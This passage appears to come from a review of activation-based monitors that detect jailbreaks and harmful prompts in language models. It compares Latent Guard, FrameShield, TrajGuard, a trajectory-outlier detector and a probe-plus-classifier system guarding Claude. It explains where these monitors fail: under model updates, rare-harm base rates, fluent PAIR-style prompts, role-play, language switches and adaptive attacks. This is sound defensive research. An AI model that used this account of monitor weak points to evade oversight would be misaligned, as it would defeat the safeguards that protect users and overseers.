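That explanation doesn't apply to template prompts on Qwen2, where Latent Guard misses almost half of the successful ones. Llama Guard flags 91.4% of the same prompts, so another model can detect the harm in the text. On the two Llama models, Latent Guard catches every successful template prompt, but its false-alarm rate on templates is unknown because the test included no harmless requests in the same templates.

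The harmless prompts in this comparison were XSTest prompts that the models had wrongly refused. Latent Guard classified all of them as harmless on Llama 2, 78.5% on Llama 3 and 91.6% on Qwen2. Llama Guard classified 84.4%, 50.0% and 50.0% as harmless, respectively.

Latent Guard was much less reliable on data unlike the prompts used to compute its averages. On ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to a chatbot, it caught 31.7% of the unsafe messages with Llama 3 and 34.0% with Qwen2, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard. With Llama 2 it caught 72.7%, but it also flagged 64.7% of the safe messages. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at zero, where a prompt is equally close to both averages, and acknowledge this may not be the best value.

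Latent Guard catches more harmful text when its harmful average includes more varied examples. On a dataset that OpenAI created for testing content moderation, it caught between 20% and 53% of the harmful text in each category when it used Llama 3 or Qwen2. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of harmful examples (50, for instance) from the relevant category to the average, it caught between 83% and 96%. These results cover only harmful text, so the change may also have increased false alarms.

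### Detecting how a request is framed

Persuasive rewriting and role-play can change how harmful a prompt looks without changing what the user wants. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) therefore try to separate a prompt's goal from its framing, which is the story, role or excuse around it. They had GPT-4.1 put the same goal in many framings and use the same framing for many goals. They started with material that included PAIR jailbreaks and harmless requests, and produced a dataset of 6,269 prompts.

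A small network then learns to turn each activation into a goal vector and a framing vector. Training makes two prompts' goal vectors similar when the prompts share a goal, and their framing vectors similar when the prompts share a framing. It also penalises overlap between the goal and framing vectors, and requires the two together to keep enough information to reconstruct the activation.

The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector, so it looks for suspicious presentation instead of harm. It learns from about 1,200 harmless prompts how framing normally varies, then flags a prompt whose framing departs too far from that pattern. The threshold should flag about 5% of harmless prompts if their framing vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution. The network learned from jailbreak framings, so the detector isn't built only on ordinary prompts.

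Farzam and colleagues compared FrameShield with JBShield, an earlier detector that looks for concepts linked to toxic content and jailbreaks in a model's activations. On eight models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the version of FrameShield that selects its layer automatically was correct on 74% to 94% of prompts, depending on the model, while JBShield was correct on 59% to 75%. On Llama-3-8B, FrameShield's advantage was only one percentage point.

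When Farzam and colleagues tested FrameShield on goal categories left out of the reference data, accuracy fell on five of eight models and rose on the other three. The largest drops were from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 59% on Vicuna 13B. If the framing vector contained no information about the goal, accuracy should have stayed about the same. The separation of framing from goal is also incomplete by their own measure. On Llama-3-8B, the framing accounts for 22% of the variation in the framing vectors, and the goal accounts for 18%. They allow some overlap on purpose, since a detector may need information about how the goal and framing fit together.

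Accuracy alone also doesn't show how often a detector flags harmless prompts. A second version of FrameShield, which reads the final layer, had an accuracy of 58% on Llama-2-7B and an F1 score of 0.70, where F1 combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If half of the test prompts were harmless, this version must have caught nearly every jailbreak but flagged about four in five harmless prompts.

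In another comparison, which used the original PAIR jailbreaks on Mistral-7B, FrameShield had higher accuracy than JBShield (92% against 88%) but a much lower F1 score (0.64 against 0.88). If F1 is defined in the usual way, these figures imply that jailbreaks made up at most about 16% of FrameShield's test prompts and at least 40% of JBShield's. The two detectors must have been tested on different mixes of prompts, so their accuracies aren't comparable.

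In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a classifier for each layer to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. They then used the classifiers to choose which layers of an abliterated Llama-3.1-8B to skip while it processed a new prompt. Skipping the layers that the classifiers rated most suspicious stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention modules in those layers stopped 61 and disrupted 8.

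These numbers are weak evidence about whether the model recognises harm. Kadali and Papalexakis counted incoherent or truncated answers to jailbreaks as successful defences, so some of the 78 may be cases where the missing layers only damaged the answer. Abliteration had also removed most of the model's tendency to refuse, so many of these prompts might have produced a harmful answer without a jailbreak. Most of the 22 prompts that still worked used personas or role-play.

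### Monitoring the answer

A monitor can also wait until the model starts to answer, when harm that was hard to read in the prompt may become visible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, built a monitor that follows the activations token by token during the answer. Its reference points come from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful plain instructions. For each answer token, it calculates

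$$r(h)=d_{\text{harmless}}(h)-d_{\text{harmful}}(h)$$

where each $d$ measures the distance from the activation $h$ to the centre of one group, giving more weight to directions in which that group varies little. A positive value means that the activation is closer to the harmful group. TrajGuard smooths the values over eight tokens and eight layers, and raises an alarm when the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row.

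At the end of the prompt, the activations for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for harmless prompts. As the model wrote its answer, the jailbreak activations moved towards the harmful group, while those for harmless answers did not. On Vicuna-7B the jailbreak average crossed the threshold almost immediately, but on Llama-2-7B it took more than 37 tokens. A service using this kind of monitor would have to hold back the beginning of each answer or risk showing users part of a harmful one.

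Liu and colleagues report that TrajGuard stopped 95% of attacks on average, with false alarms below 1.5%. They tested it against 12 kinds of attack on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These figures cover both the activation monitor and a second check. When the monitor raises an alarm, TrajGuard pauses the answer and uses the target model to classify the prompt and partial answer as safe or unsafe. This check can cancel false alarms, so the low false-alarm rate doesn't show how well the activations separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

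The comparison with other defences has a similar problem, because Liu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and another text classifier only to filter prompts, while TrajGuard could also use the answer. Giving the classifiers the same partial answers would show whether using activations improves on reading the text alone. TrajGuard defines its two groups with plain instructions but chooses its layers by how robustly they mark jailbreaks as harmful, so its design still depends partly on jailbreaks.

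Masked diffusion language models start with blank positions for the whole answer and fill them in over several passes, so a monitor can read activations at those positions before the model has written any text. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that in these models, a linear classifier on the prompt's activations detected PAIR attacks well but missed many prompts from DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models. Activations at the blank answer positions revealed many of the missed prompts. This signal must have come from the prompt, because the model had not yet written any of the answer.

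## What limits geometric monitoring as a defence

Harmful prompts made up a large share of the prompts in most of these tests, but they are rare in ordinary use, so a monitor that seldom flags a harmless prompt can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Developers also keep changing the models that monitors read, and some users look for ways to evade the monitors.

### False alarms when harmful prompts are rare

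Llorente-Saguer's fitted directions had a mean AUROC of 0.982, but they detected only 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The plain difference of means had almost the same AUROC but detected 70.6%.

AUROC can hide such gaps because it averages the detection rate over every possible false-alarm rate. If $D(f)$ is the share of harmful prompts caught when a share $f$ of harmless prompts trigger an alarm, then

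$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\int_0^1 D(f)\,df$$

AUROC averages a detector's detection rate over all false-alarm rates, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. A detector that caught no attacks at false-alarm rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99, but it would be useless to a service that needs a false-alarm rate below 1%.

Llorente-Saguer ran four public detectors on the same prompts for comparison. WildGuard and ShieldGemma, like Llama Guard 3, are separate language models that read the text of a prompt.

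| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Fitted harm direction | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

ShieldGemma did badly mainly because of the alarming-sounding safe prompts in XSTest. When the harmless prompts were everyday Alpaca instructions, it caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, depending on the harmful dataset. When they came from XSTest, it caught 15% to 31%.

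The figures for the harm direction are also imprecise. The test had 750 harmless prompts, so seven or eight of them determine where the 1% threshold falls. For the abliterated Qwen2.5 model, the 95% interval for the detection rate ran from 45.5% to 84.0%.

Now suppose that a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 79.7% of harmful prompts at 1% false alarms finds about 80 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, which is 999. The share of alarms that are correct is

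$$\frac{79.7}{79.7+999}\approx 7.4\%$$

Catching all 100 harmful prompts would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 80 harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of 0.08%.

This problem doesn't show up in tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In an earlier paper, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), Llorente-Saguer built a detector from 200 harmless prompts and tested it on 520 harmful and 520 harmless ones. When he set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts, between 87.5% and 92.8% of the alarms were correct, depending on the model, which implies that the detector flagged 7% to 13% of the harmless prompts. At those rates, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct in the stream of 100,000.

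The false-alarm rate can also change in deployment. Researchers usually choose a threshold on curated instructions, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the same threshold may give a very different rate on chatbot traffic. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trains a linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations and tests it on datasets left out of training. The classifier caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, or 59.5% and 3.7% at a stricter threshold. PromptGuard 2, a text classifier, caught fewer jailbreaks (48.5%) but flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, about 11% of PromptGuard 2's alarms would be correct, compared with 1.6% for the activation classifier at its stricter threshold.

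Changing how activations are read can improve detection. Across the four chat models Llorente-Saguer tested, average detection at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 81.3% with max-pooling on plain text to 90.8% at the last prompt token with the chat template. But that result is for plain harmful prompts, and Doda's probes at the same token missed many harmful requests in jailbreak templates.

The more promising reply is to send flagged prompts to a slower classifier instead of refusing them outright. Llorente-Saguer's monitor adds about 4 milliseconds to a request that the model is already processing, while the three text classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds each, so a service could run the monitor on every prompt and the classifier only on those it flags. The classifier would clear most of the false alarms, but it couldn't recover harmful prompts the monitor missed.

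### Directions that move when the model changes

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test a monitor on the model they built it for. But developers often fine-tune their models after release or store the weights at lower precision to save memory, and either change can alter the activations that the monitor reads.

Llorente-Saguer measured the effect of chat training by taking a harm direction from each base model and using it on the chat model built from it. In Gemma-3, with 1 billion parameters, the difference of means at layer 19 rotated by 73 degrees between the two. At 1% false alarms, the chat model's own direction caught 75.1% of harmful prompts and the old direction caught 17.5%. AUROC fell much less, from 0.979 to 0.922. (The directions from different pooling methods were also about 73 degrees apart, but that is a coincidence.)

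The other three families changed less. Their directions rotated by 17 to 39 degrees, and detection fell by 0.6 to 7.3 percentage points. In larger Qwen3.5 models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the rotation was 16 to 18 degrees and the largest drop in detection was 9.4 points. Only one family showed a severe loss, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

A monitor can still work after a large rotation of the harm direction. Llama-3.2's base direction was 52 degrees from that of its abliterated version, but it detected 73.3% of harmful prompts in the abliterated model, slightly more than the 70.1% detected with that model's own direction. Several directions can separate harmful from harmless prompts, so the angle alone doesn't show whether a monitor still works, and the monitor has to be tested on the new model.

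Llorente-Saguer measured the 17.5% for Gemma-3 with the threshold reset to give exactly 1% false alarms on the chat model. If an operator keeps the old threshold, an update can also push more harmless prompts over it by causing a common shift, as a wrapper can.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds this pattern after ordinary updates that developers released for their models. An unchanged probe's false-alarm rate moved while its AUROC hardly changed. Not every update did serious damage; between Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version, the false-alarm rate changed by no more than a factor of two.

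Refitting the direction is a good solution to this problem. Each version of Gemma-3 had an AUROC above 0.969 with its own direction, so the harm signal survived chat training and the monitor had only been using the wrong direction to detect it. Refitting also takes little data and compute, since the difference of means stopped improving at about 50 labelled prompts per group and takes less than a millisecond to compute once the activations are available.

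The operator also has to notice when an update has damaged the monitor. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* recommends running a trusted set of harmless prompts through the updated model and estimating the false-alarm rate at the current threshold. This check caught most of the damaging updates. A test of whether the probe still ranked prompts correctly missed most of these, and a general test for changes in the activations flagged about half of the updates that had done no damage. Because the false-alarm check uses only harmless prompts, it can't establish that the monitor still catches jailbreaks.

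Training a model to lower a probe's score makes the problem more serious. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that an unchanged probe's score can fall during such training even though the unwanted behaviour continues. The paper therefore also tests probes that are updated as the model changes.

### Attacks and languages outside the tests

Llorente-Saguer notes that he didn't test optimised suffixes, attacks spread over several turns, harmful requests in varied styles, or switches to another language. He thinks his linear account is most likely to fail on adversarial input.

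Other studies fill part of this gap. Latent Guard caught nearly all successful suffix prompts in Zhao and colleagues' tests. This is encouraging for geometric monitors in general, but a suffix could affect Llorente-Saguer's main detector differently, because it takes a projection after max-pooling, while Latent Guard compares cosines at the last instruction token. With max-pooling, text added to a prompt can raise the values in the pooled vector but never lower them. Higher values can either raise or lower the harm score, because the direction used for the projection can give some of them negative weight.

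In a long conversation, a user can spread a harmful aim over several messages that each look harmless on their own. The activations at the latest message can contain information about the earlier ones, but a direction fitted on short, single commands may not capture harm that is clear only from the whole conversation. Researchers would need to test the direction on harmful and harmless conversations of the same length, because otherwise a difference in length could explain the separation between them.

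Other languages need a similar comparison. If the direction represents what a request means, it may work in languages that the model understands well. If it partly represents English wording, detection could fall in other languages, or harmless prompts could trigger more alarms. An average over all users could hide this, because a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate overall might have a much higher rate for speakers of a less common language.

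### Attackers who adapt, and outliers as a warning sign

Researchers have published attacks designed to defeat representation-based detectors, and these have succeeded against several of them. One was JBShield, which Farzam and colleagues had compared with FrameShield. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) then looked at where the prompts that passed JBShield's toxic-content check lie in Llama-3-8B's activations.

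On average, those prompts lay between the harmless and harmful groups, in a region that few prompts from either group occupy. Suppose that harmless prompts have an average cosine of 0.3 with some direction, harmful prompts average −0.3, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. A monitor that flags cosines below −0.1 would pass a prompt at 0. But that prompt is six standard deviations from the average of either group, which is itself suspicious.

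Derya and Sunar built a detector on this idea, called Representation Trajectory Verification. It takes the cosine between a prompt's activation and a difference-of-means direction at three layers (18, 25 and 32) and at each of the last five tokens. The resulting 15 numbers form a fingerprint $f$. The detector then measures the fingerprint's distance from the harmless group and from the harmful group, and keeps the smaller of the two:

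$$d_{\pm}(f)=\sqrt{(f-\mu_{\pm})^{\top}\Sigma_{\pm}^{-1}(f-\mu_{\pm})}\qquad\qquad M(f)=\min(d_{+},d_{-})$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average fingerprints of harmless and harmful prompts, and $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ describe how each group varies. As in TrajGuard, a difference counts for more where a group varies little. The detector flags a prompt when $M$ is above a threshold, set so that it flags about 5% of the ordinary prompts used for calibration.

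This detector looks for unusual prompts rather than harmful ones, so it needs no jailbreaks for calibration. It is meant to pass plain harmful prompts, because they lie near the harmful group and the model normally refuses them. It therefore can't replace a harm monitor on a model that often answers plain harmful requests.

The test used 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones. The detector had an AUROC of 0.9946 and caught all 164 attack prompts at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. At the 1% threshold it caught 133 (81.1%), but this figure is uncertain because about two of the 200 non-attack prompts determine that threshold. At its normal setting, the detector flagged 7 of the 100 harmless prompts. At that rate, 100,000 mostly harmless prompts would produce about 7,000 false alarms.

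The results didn't depend much on which calibration prompts Derya and Sunar used, and 20 from each group were enough to catch at least 97% of the attack prompts. A version that read only layer 18 instead of three layers still caught 97.6%.

On nine standard attacks, with 50 prompts each, the detector caught every prompt from five attacks and 96% from a sixth. It caught 88% for GCG, 72% for AutoDAN and 58% for PAIR, while JBShield scored 98%, 97% and 77% on these three. However, JBShield is calibrated using 30 examples of each attack, on the assumption that the defender knows which attack to expect. Derya and Sunar suggest that PAIR is difficult because its fluent prompts have activations close to those of harmless ones, so a detector that looks for outliers can miss them.

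Two of the five attacks with perfect detection translate the request into Zulu or encode it in Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. The calibration prompts were ordinary English, so a harmless question in Zulu might look just as unusual as a harmful one. Derya and Sunar measured false alarms only on ordinary prompts. They also included no harmless requests with added text like that in the 164 attack prompts, so such requests might look just as unusual as the attacks.

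Derya and Sunar also tested attackers who knew everything about the new detector. The best of these attacks succeeded in 7% of cases and needed about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute the low rate to a conflict between making the model comply and making the prompt look harmless. It is unclear why these aims should conflict, since models also comply with harmless prompts. The low rate may partly reflect the limits of the attacks they tried, and they leave open whether the detector would withstand attackers with more direct access to the model. They tested only Llama-3-8B, so the layers and thresholds would need to be chosen again for any other model.

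### Probes as part of a layered system

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that people propose using probes on commercial models largely because probes need little compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic combined a probe with a text classifier to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system covers requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

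A linear probe reads Claude's activations throughout each exchange, including while Claude writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, because an answer can look innocent until one knows the question. The final score combines both:

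$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside the live service, in a shadow deployment, on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. For every 100,000 queries, the probe sent about 5,500 (5.5%) to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 50 (0.05%) for refusal. A probe that refused 5.5% of all queries by itself would be unusable, but that rate is acceptable for a first filter.

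The 0.05% includes any harmful queries that the system flagged correctly, so false refusals made up at most that share of traffic. This is far below the 1% used for harm directions, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the system covers one narrow group of topics and harm directions cover many kinds of harm. The system added about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier version, which ran the full classifier on every exchange.

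Unlike a plain harm direction, which is derived from short prompts at a single layer, the probe uses activations from all layers and is trained on complete exchanges, most of them synthetic. The training data seems to have included real attacks too. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe only on exchanges by red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) whose work had not been used for training, which implies that other red-teamers' exchanges had been.

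Each training exchange has one label, $y$, even though a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. To deal with this, the training first averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$. It then gives more weight to the tokens where that average is high:

$$L=\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big)\qquad\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

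BCE is a standard penalty for wrong predictions, $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The probe receives almost no penalty for rating the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless, but a large one for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the ordinary chatbot conversations in WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe did nearly as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers.

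The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so it may partly respond to topic. Because it appears to have been trained on attacks, it may recognise an attack's style as well as the harm in the request. That would help a defence, but the probe's success therefore doesn't show that a direction fitted on plain prompts would still detect harm during a jailbreak.

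Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. A detailed answer had to score at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. No attack got detailed answers to all eight questions.

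That is one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation of classifiers. The difference is encouraging but rests on very few events. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 12% chance of yielding one or none. The questions, the rewards and the guarded model also changed between the two tests.

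The red-teamers could adapt to the system's refusals, which makes this a harder test than a fixed set of old jailbreaks. But they reached the model only through Anthropic's interface and couldn't inspect its activations, unlike the strongest attackers in Derya and Sunar's study. Skilled attackers outside the reward programme had used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find jailbreaks that worked across the target questions on an earlier two-stage version without a probe.
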